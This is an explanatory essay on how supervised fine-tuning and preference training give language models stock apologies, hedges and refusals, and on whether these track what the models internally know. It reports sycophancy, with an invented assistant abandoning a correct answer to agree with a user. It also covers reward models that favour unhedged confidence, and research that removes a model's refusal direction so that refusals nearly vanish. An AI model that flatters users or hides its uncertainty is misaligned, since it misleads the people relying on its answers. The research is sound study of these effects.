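# Trained apologies, hedges and refusals in language models, and what the models know

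## How a language model is trained to talk like an assistant

Chat assistants built on large language models apologise, hedge and refuse in a few recurring phrases, such as "I apologise for the confusion", "I'm not certain" and "I can't help with that". The models first learn to write from an enormous body of text, and developers then make these phrases likely through further training. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user says this is wrong and the capital is Sydney. The assistant replies, "I apologise for the confusion. You're right, the capital of Australia is Sydney."

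A person who apologized like that would have changed their mind, lost their nerve, or never been sure. A language model may also apologize because training has made an apology the most likely response to an objection, whatever the model has stored about Australia. If the same user asks again in a new conversation, the model may well answer Canberra, so the apology may not show what the model knows.

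To measure the honesty of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, its developers at OpenAI would have had to compare its output with its "belief" about the right answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) saw no way to read beliefs out of "a big black box", so they checked whether the model's statements were true instead. Researchers have since found ways to read some of what goes on inside language models, though mostly in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which are smaller than the largest systems of 2026.

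### Predicting text

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

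A model with only this training is called a base model, and it is poor at conversation. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the list of questions. This example comes from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also gave the largest base model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the correct answer, George W. Bush, but had not been trained to stop there and continued with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

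### Copying example replies

Supervised fine-tuning supplies the habit. Developers wrap each conversation in a fixed template, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and train the model on example conversations. The loss is the same as before, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the reply:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

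where $x$ is everything before the reply and $y$ is the example reply. Suppose an example contains a user's objection followed by "I apologise for the confusion". The objection is context and the apology is the target, so the loss falls as the apology becomes likelier after objections of that sort. No term in the formula refers to whether the model had the answer right. There is also a choice about long conversations: some developers count only the final reply, others count every assistant reply along the way. On the latter setting, an example in which the assistant blunders and then apologises teaches the blunder too.

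In an exercise that Lambert sets for readers, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after only a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end where they should. InstructGPT's example set had about 13,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million examples.

Base models already produce the phrases that fine-tuning makes more common. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and counted replies that opened with wording such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The base model did this 21% of the time, compared with 99% for the version with supervised fine-tuning.

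### Learning from comparisons

Preference training works from judgements between replies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which they ranked. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, with a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$. The developers then train a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single score $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and reply. The usual recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, on which the probability that a rater prefers one reply depends only on the difference in scores:

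$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is again a negative log-probability, this time of the rater's choice. If the preferred reply scores one point higher than the other, the model assigns that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The score reflects whatever influenced the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also prioritised helpfulness to the user during training and told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A reward model fitted to such choices learns to favour true answers to the extent that raters could recognise the truth and cared about it.

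The last step trains the assistant itself to earn a high score without drifting too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how much their probabilities differ. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgments, and a model trained without the penalty will learn to give replies that score well for bad reasons. A large $\beta$ keeps the assistant close to the starting model.

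Lambert derives the ideal solution to this problem, which actual training only approximates:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So each reply's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Go back to Canberra, with made-up numbers. After the objection, say, the starting model apologises 10% of the time and stands by its answer 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the apology one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal assistant apologises 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$ it apologises 86% of the time. The calculation made no use of any fact about Australia. Raters may have favoured apologies because in most of their examples the user really was right, or because they liked the tone; the arithmetic is the same. (Fitting a reply to what the user seems to want, at the expense of accuracy, goes by the name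 of sycophancy.)

This three-step recipe dates from 2022, and practice has changed a lot since. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs. Most add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. For several recent open models, developers did one round of supervised fine-tuning, trained a set of specialists from the result and merged their skills into one final model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Imitation and reward are still the basic methods, but nobody outside the largest companies can say exactly which stage taught a given assistant to use a given phrase.

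The training stage that produced a habit may matter, since supervised fine-tuning seems to disturb a model more than reinforcement learning does. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets from directions such as "north" and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. This is probably because reinforcement learning works on replies the model itself produces, so each update stays close to what the model already does, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves it towards text from another source. Navigating streets is very different from apologising, and the experiment rewarded correct moves rather than pleasing a rater, but the result suggests that a training stage can change more than it was meant to.

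### Reading activations and pushing on them

To see whether the model still represents Canberra as the capital while it apologises, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. In the models discussed here, each layer produces several thousand of them at every token. Activations change with the text, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

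A linear probe is about the simplest tool for reading a model's activations. Researchers collect activations for many true and many false statements, then fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the probe also works on statements that weren't used to fit it, the activations carry information about truth or something correlated with it. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A cruder way to find such a direction, called the difference in means, is to subtract the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

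Papers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness and sentiment. Their best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means.

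A high AUROC does not establish that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, and observe how the output changes. Adding a "true" direction, for example, might change the model's verdict on a statement from "false" to "true". Because adding any direction may change the output, a careful experiment also tests a random one. *The Confidence Manifold* reports this comparison in its 2026 steering experiments. Between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other, a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction changed it by less than one point, well within chance.

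Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading was not the best for steering. They compared directions at equal strength, meaning that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. A weak steering result from a good probe may therefore mean only that the researchers steered along the wrong direction.

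Measuring calibration requires access to a model's output but not its activations. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. That confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer or the confidence it states in words, and these can differ. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned assistants were less well calibrated than their base models and tended to be overconfident. They looked for the cause in a group of neurons known to regulate confidence, but those neurons were much the same before and after fine-tuning, and the cause remains unknown.

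### Two views of what fine-tuning does

Two simple accounts describe how trained phrases relate to what the model knows. On the overlay view, fine-tuning adds phrases without changing the model's knowledge. The assistant apologises because a user has objected, and is equally likely to do so whether its answer was right or wrong. On the connection view, fine-tuning links phrases to signals the base model already had, such as an internal sign of doubt, so the model produces the phrase when the signal is strong.

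The overlay view resembles the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of the paper *LIMA*, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning and afterwards learns only which format to use with people. Lambert thinks this is badly out of date. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. But someone could accept the whole hypothesis and still hold the connection view, because the hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge came from, not what triggers an apology.

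Du and colleagues made the best direct comparison here of models' knowledge before and after fine-tuning, mostly using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They copied activations from a run on a true statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in the United States", into a run on a false statement, one position at a time, and recorded where this pushed the model's verdict towards "true". The resulting maps for the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model and its finished assistant correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, including one built from facts in fine-tuning data. A truth probe trained on the base model also worked on the assistant, scoring within four percentage points of a probe trained on the assistant itself. However, activations from the base model nearly always worked when copied into the assistant, while copying the other way often failed, which suggests that fine-tuning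 had also added new representations.

The results for refusal were different. Adding the assistant's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse 8% of them. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. But in the version with supervised fine-tuning alone, the base model's direction still produced refusals to 85% of harmless requests. A new refusal direction is also consistent with either account, since it could be a new habit that responds to surface features of the request or a new connection to an existing signal of danger.

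The two views differ on what triggers the phrase. If the overlay view is right about apologies, an assistant should apologise for the correct answer, Canberra, about as often as for a wrong one, and raising or lowering its internal signal of doubt should make little difference. If the connection view is right, the rate of apology should rise and fall with that signal, including when researchers change it. One view may hold for apologies and the other for refusals.

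A phrase that follows its signal closely can still mislead, because the signal may be wrong. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. When a model had been wrong and had wavered between answers, steering made it decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random push of the same strength. When it had given the same wrong answer nearly every time, steering made it decline only 2 to 5 points more often.

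## Stock phrases learned from example replies

A model can learn to say "I can't help with that" only after someone has written the sentence or preferred it to another reply. OpenAI published some of its guidance for this work in the *Model Spec* (2024), which began as a draft set of guidelines for the researchers and data labellers who produce the data for preference training. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, but had taken parts of it from guidance already in use.

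### What OpenAI asks for

In the draft, OpenAI recommends that the assistant say "I don't know", "I'm not sure" or "I was unable to solve" when it has no leading guess at an answer, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has a guess that could easily be wrong. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

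This ranking doesn't determine when to hedge, because it orders the outcomes without giving the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the assistant's best guess is right with probability $p$. A confident answer then scores $4p - 2$ points on average, a hedged answer scores $2p - 1$, and no answer scores 0. The confident answer is best above $p = 0.5$ and no answer is best below it, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead of −2, hedging becomes the best choice between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$. Two labellers could therefore both follow OpenAI's ranking and still teach very different amounts of hedging.

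Labellers also can't see the assistant's leading guess. Someone who has never heard of a certain battle may write "I'm not sure" as the example reply, although the model has the date stored. Someone who looked the date up may write a confident answer that the model has no way of producing. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy both, so it partly learns when labellers are unsure. (Some researchers get round this by quizzing the model first and writing "I don't know" only where it fails.)

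OpenAI wanted refusals to be one sentence long and never preachy. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which accompanied the draft Spec, lists "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to a request for shoplifting tips, but as a bad reply to a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

The draft has no section on apologising, but the announcement contains one relevant example. In it, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has said that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. OpenAI's ideal reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" The non-ideal reply opens "I apologize, but I cannot agree" and calls the claim a misconception. An assistant trained on this example would learn to stop arguing, regardless of what it has stored about the shape of the Earth. OpenAI seems to have been uneasy about this too, since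 it specifically asked for feedback on the principle.

Later editions changed some of the wording. In February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some kinds of harmful request require "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI (2025) had changed this to "refusal or safe completion", which roughly means answering as far as is safe. Both editions list expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of the assistant's errors. On that reasoning, an assistant should hedge more when a mistake would do more harm, even if it is no less likely to be right. The 2024 draft already included this advice for high-stakes situations. Hedges used partly as a safety measure are a poorer guide to what the model knows, because they also depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

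The February edition of the Model Spec kept the heading "Express uncertainty" from the 2024 draft and added "Don't be sycophantic". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists both. OpenAI described that edition's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". By March 2026, OpenAI was calling the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in August the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how assistants should handle false premises, and removed guidance for models older than its reasoning models.

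### Refusals in public datasets

OpenAI has not published the data it builds from its specification, so public datasets are a better source of example replies. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They began with a small set of refusals, searched for replies with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning), and had a language model check the candidates. GPT-4o then proposed a label for each refusal, and one of eight human annotators checked it.

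Their 16 categories fall into two families. In a "should not" refusal, the assistant declines because, for example, the request is illegal or would invade someone's privacy. In a "cannot" refusal, it declines because it lacks something it needs, such as the ability to draw pictures, news from after its training data ends, or the program the user wants it to fix. A request can belong to both families, as when a user asks a text-only model for an obscene image. Von Recum and colleagues considered a separate category for ethical objections but dropped it because so many refusals mention ethics alongside another reason.

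"Cannot" refusals are more troublesome to copy than "should not" refusals because they are claims about the model's abilities. Developers often have one language model write the example replies for another, and "I can't create images" may be true of the first model but false of the second. The loss from supervised fine-tuning is the same either way, so a model could learn to disclaim an ability it has. "Should not" refusals are easier to reuse, since two assistants may well have the same policy on shoplifting.

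### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Two papers from 2023 argued that fine-tuning teaches little besides style. In the better-known one, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis. They reasoned that if a base model has only a format left to learn, a small set of examples should be enough.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. The questions were varied, but the replies were deliberately uniform. The researchers selected highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, excluding any in the first person, and edited wikiHow articles so that "This article" became "The following answer". They also wrote 200 replies themselves, many of which acknowledge the question before answering it. In early experiments, they found that this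 consistent format generally helped.

Human raters judged the resulting model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training, in 65%. These were strong results against the assistants available in April 2023. But the raters chose the reply they preferred overall, which is only weak evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from. The experiment does show that a model can learn a consistent manner from very few examples.

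Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples had harmful prompts, each paired with a partial or full refusal and an explanation. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. A handful of refusals can therefore teach a model to refuse, but this model seems to have learned to recognise only the more obvious cases.

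The other paper looked at individual tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned assistant answer a question $q$, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position $t$ they gave the base model the same question and the assistant's reply so far, and looked up where the assistant's next token $o_t$ stood in the base model's ranking:

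$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

If the rank $\eta_t$ is 1, the base model would have chosen the same token, and the position is unshifted. Positions with rank 2 or 3 are marginal. Positions with rank 4 or beyond are shifted, which means the base model was unlikely to produce the assistant's token.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters and reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in each pair. In two of the pairs, the assistant had only supervised fine-tuning. The shifted tokens included openings such as "Thank" and "Hello", connecting words such as "However", and pieces of apologies and refusals such as "sorry", "apolog" and "cannot". Names and facts mostly fell in unshifted positions.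 The shifts were concentrated at the start of a reply. After about five tokens, the assistant's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model reply like an assistant without fine-tuning it. They put three example exchanges and some general instructions before the user's question and let the model continue the text. On their own test set, this matched or beat some fine-tuned assistants, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with preference training. The example replies followed a fixed style: affirm the question, give some background, list the details, and close with a summary and a safety disclaimer.

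The small share of shifted tokens is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because the method always gives the base model the assistant's own preceding words as context. In the apology about Canberra, "apologise" may be the only token the base model would not have chosen. Given "I apologise for the confusion. You're right, the capital of Australia is", the base model may well continue with "Sydney", since that is how such a passage usually goes. The method would then count "Sydney" as unshifted and attribute the false answer to the base model, although the user got it because fine-tuning had changed one word of style near the start.

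### Separating style from deeper changes

More recent work has tried to measure how much of fine-tuning is superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, made use of how a language model is built. The inner layers turn the text so far into a vector of activations, $h$, and a final matrix $W$ turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. They kept the inner layers of a Llama 2 base model fixed and trained only a correction to the final matrix:

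$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\, h_{\text{base}}$$

The correction was trained to match the next-token probabilities of the finished Llama 2 assistant. It can make "sorry" or "However" more likely based on what the base model has already computed, but it can't change how the inner layers process the text. Any gains from the correction are therefore superficial by the paper's definition.

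| Measure, 7-billion-parameter models | Base | Base with new final matrix | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score, harmful requests | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| School maths problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |

The correction recovered all the improvement in safety. Averaged over models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, it recovered 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. A large gap in truthfulness remained for the larger model. The finished assistant gave truthful and informative answers 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the corrected base model.

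One example shows that a change of style can improve a model's reasoning without fully correcting it. The question asks for the total price of several dozen pastries. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The corrected model opened with "To find the total cost" and worked out each item properly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The finished assistant gave the correct total, 694. Opening in the assistant's manner led the corrected model to set out the steps, which helped it get everything right except the final sum. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to train tone alone, because each word a model generates depends on the words before it, so a new way of talking can change the answers. The change helped here, but it won't necessarily help in other cases.

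Chen, Perin and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on the LIMA examples. Its harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, probably because nearly all the examples show an assistant doing what the user asks. A base model often fails to help with a harmful request only because it rambles, and teaching it to give orderly, useful replies removes that protection. The 13 refusals among the examples evidently weren't enough to prevent the rise in the smaller model.

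The safety result shows that a model can learn to refuse without any change to its inner layers, but it can't show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves those layers unchanged. It also doesn't prove the overlay view, on which fine-tuning adds phrases without connecting them to anything the model knows. The corrected model refused harmful requests and still attempted maths problems. Since the new final matrix works on the base model's activations, those activations must already have differed between the two kinds of request in a way that a single matrix could use.

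Du and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning changed models' internal handling of refusal more than their handling of truth. It left stored facts in place and barely altered the direction for truth, which could still change the output. They measured this effect by adding the direction to a model's activations while it judged statements true or false, and recording how far its verdict moved as a percentage of the maximum possible shift. Across six datasets, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 assistant's own direction moved its verdicts by 62% to 88% of that maximum, and the base model's direction moved the assistant's verdicts by 66% to 90%.

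The base model's refusal direction had very little in common with the finished assistant's. Du and colleagues computed each direction as the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed each direction from the assistant's activations and counted how many replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal phrase. With nothing removed, 98% did. Removing the assistant's own direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's left it at 95%. So the phrase depends on a direction that fine-tuning either created or shifted.

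In a version of the model with supervised fine-tuning alone, removing its own refusal direction only cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 79%. Preference training may later gather refusal into a single direction, but this comparison can't isolate its effect because the Allen Institute for AI made that version and Meta made the finished assistant, using different data. Counting opening phrases can also overcount refusals, since a reply may begin "I am sorry" and then comply.

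The fourth comparison, on confidence, rules out less than the others because Du and colleagues looked at only ten neurons per model, all in the last layer. There could be a change in many other parts of the model.

### Models with no assistant training

If fine-tuning connects a phrase such as "I don't know" to an internal sign of doubt, a model without fine-tuning might have the sign but lack the connection. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, using a model they trained from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The model has 318 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its 1.56 billion tokens of training text include many conventional ways of professing ignorance, but no replies from modern assistants.

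As the internal sign they used perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Chen, Lian and colleagues wrote 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, such as a Tang general's campaign against the Arab Empire, and 92 of real events with an invented detail added. In one of the last set, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures.

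To look for expressed doubt, they sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each question at seven points during training and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". The model used such phrases in about 2% to 8% of its continuations of unfamiliar questions, with no upward trend. When asked what Bitcoin is, it wrote about the jade that nobles carried in Zhou dynasty court ritual. Over the same training period, the perplexity of invented events grew from 1.21 to 1.50 times that of real ones.

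The phrases of doubt were more common after familiar questions (8.3%) than after unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen, Lian and colleagues attribute this to etiquette. Officials in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, so the model learned the phrase as part of answering. If so, it is a stock phrase learned from example replies, in this case those of courtiers. The seven measurements come from a single training run, though, and Chen, Lian and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive.

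They found much the same with seven older base models, four English and three Japanese, of up to 1.56 billion parameters. Invented history was more surprising than real history to all four English models, but their output included expressions of doubt at about the same low rate whether or not a question was answerable. The largest of them completed a sentence about the population of Mars with a figure of 6.6 billion. The Japanese models were trained largely on Wikipedia, and their output hardly ever included expressions of doubt. For the two smaller Japanese models, invented history was no more surprising than real history, so they had no internal signal to express.

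The evidence that the model can recognize invented events without expressing doubt about them is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The growth from 1.21 to 1.50 comes from a small tracking set with three prompts of each kind, too few for the gap between real and invented events to be statistically significant. Perplexity also depends on how familiar the wording is. A phrase from one of the real prompts occurs 40 times in the training text, while "campaign against the Arab Empire" never occurs, so the model may be reacting to unfamiliar wording without representing that the event is false. The test of expressed doubt also used different questions rather than the descriptions whose perplexity was measured.

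Chen, Lian and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" takes explicit training, for instance with human feedback. Their results suggest that predicting text isn't enough in small models. But none of their eight models had any assistant training, so the experiment can't show whether such training connects the phrase to the signal or only makes the phrase more common.

Larger base models behave differently, at least for refusals. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Du and colleagues, found that base models refuse some harmful requests, and that a refusal direction taken from a finished assistant also works in the base model. The Llama 3.1 base model that Du and colleagues tested opened with a refusal phrase for 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones. Its refusals were rare but depended on the request, whereas the Classical Chinese model expressed doubt more often where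 it was less warranted.

Adding the base model's own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but removing the direction only lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%. The base model must have had other ways of producing the phrase. It may have learned them from ordinary human refusals, or from chatbot transcripts in the web pages it trained on. If it learned them from transcripts, some of what looks like a base model's natural behaviour comes indirectly from the fine-tuning of other models. The Classical Chinese model could not have learned anything this way.

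## Which phrases preference training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model how to apologise, hedge and refuse, and preference training then changes how often it does so. Raters usually judge whole replies, but if a phrase appears more often in the replies they choose than in those they reject, training makes it more common, even if nobody noticed it.

### From a rated reply to a favoured phrase

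Suppose a model can word the same answer in two ways, "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain". At the optimum of the preference objective, the ratio of the two wordings' probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{confident})}{\pi^*(\text{hedged})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{confident})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hedged})} \; e^{(r_{\text{confident}} - r_{\text{hedged}})/\beta}$$

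Suppose confident wording receives 0.4 more reward than hedged wording, whether or not the answer is right, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of confident wording by $e^{0.4/0.1} = e^4$, or about 55. An even split between the two becomes about 98 to 2, and a model that hedged 90% of the time before training would hedge 14% of the time afterward.

Rewarding truth as well doesn't change this. If a correct answer earns two extra points, it earns them with or without a hedge, so the points cancel in the ratio. Wrong answers become rarer, but the ones that remain still lose their hedges.

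The starting model's hedges may have been informative. Suppose it hedged 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. After training with the same reward gap, it hedges 7% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the right ones. A hedge is now a better sign of a wrong answer than before, but users will rarely see one, and 93% of wrong answers come without one.

Actual training approaches this optimum in many small steps. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several replies to one prompt, and the training algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Every token in an above-average reply becomes more likely, and every token in a below-average reply becomes less likely. Imagine four replies, where being right earns 1 point and sounding confident earns 0.4:

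| Reply | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1.4 | +0.7 |
| Hedged and right | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The confident wording gets a net push of +0.4 and the hedged wording −0.4, although each was right half the time.

### Confident wording

The gap of 0.4 is made up. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a real gap in models and datasets from 2023. They also compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version both produced more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", while the version with preference training did the opposite.

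They then had an open reward model score questions about capital cities, each paired with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so the scores can't have depended on whether an answer was right.

The bias among human raters was much smaller. In the datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so raters didn't reward emphasis. The mild penalty on hedges is still enough to make a model sound surer, because people take plain statements as confident. When 25 people played a trivia game with an AI adviser, they relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

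Writers tend to hedge when they are unsure, so raters may have rejected hedged replies simply because those replies were worse. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same reply, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) added and the other with a random low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the reply. However, preference datasets contain few numerical confidence scores, so this bias must have come from something more general in the data, and it may not be equally strong for ordinary hedges.

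One of the models they tested, Tülu 2, never had a separate reward model. Its developers trained it directly on pairs of replies, a method called DPO (direct preference optimisation). Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward implied by such training, up to a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

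Researchers who have both a model and its starting model can calculate how much training favoured one wording over another. For Tülu 2, this implied reward was higher for high confidence scores.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low on chosen replies and low above high on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. If $\hat r$ is the score of the reply with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

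$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for a reply that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 for a reply that scores one point below. This encourages confidence in replies that the reward model scores highly, which are not always the true ones.

On a set of common-sense questions, the adjusted reward cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 points to 5, with no loss of accuracy. The model stated lower confidence overall, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (the AUROC stayed at 0.58).

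### Agreement with the user

Reward models have other stylistic biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery. A flattering rewrite might begin "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

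The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The four reward models were close to people on sycophancy but disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for vagueness and jargon. Unlike a hedged reply, a vague one such as "Exercise supports health" sounds confident, and it is hard to prove wrong because it claims so little. Training that penalises hedges and favours vagueness could therefore teach a model to avoid errors without expressing doubt.

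Agreement with the user also influences which replies people choose. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed, and used these descriptions to predict which one people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Other things being equal, it raised the chance that a rater would choose a reply by up to about six percentage points. Being truthful also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

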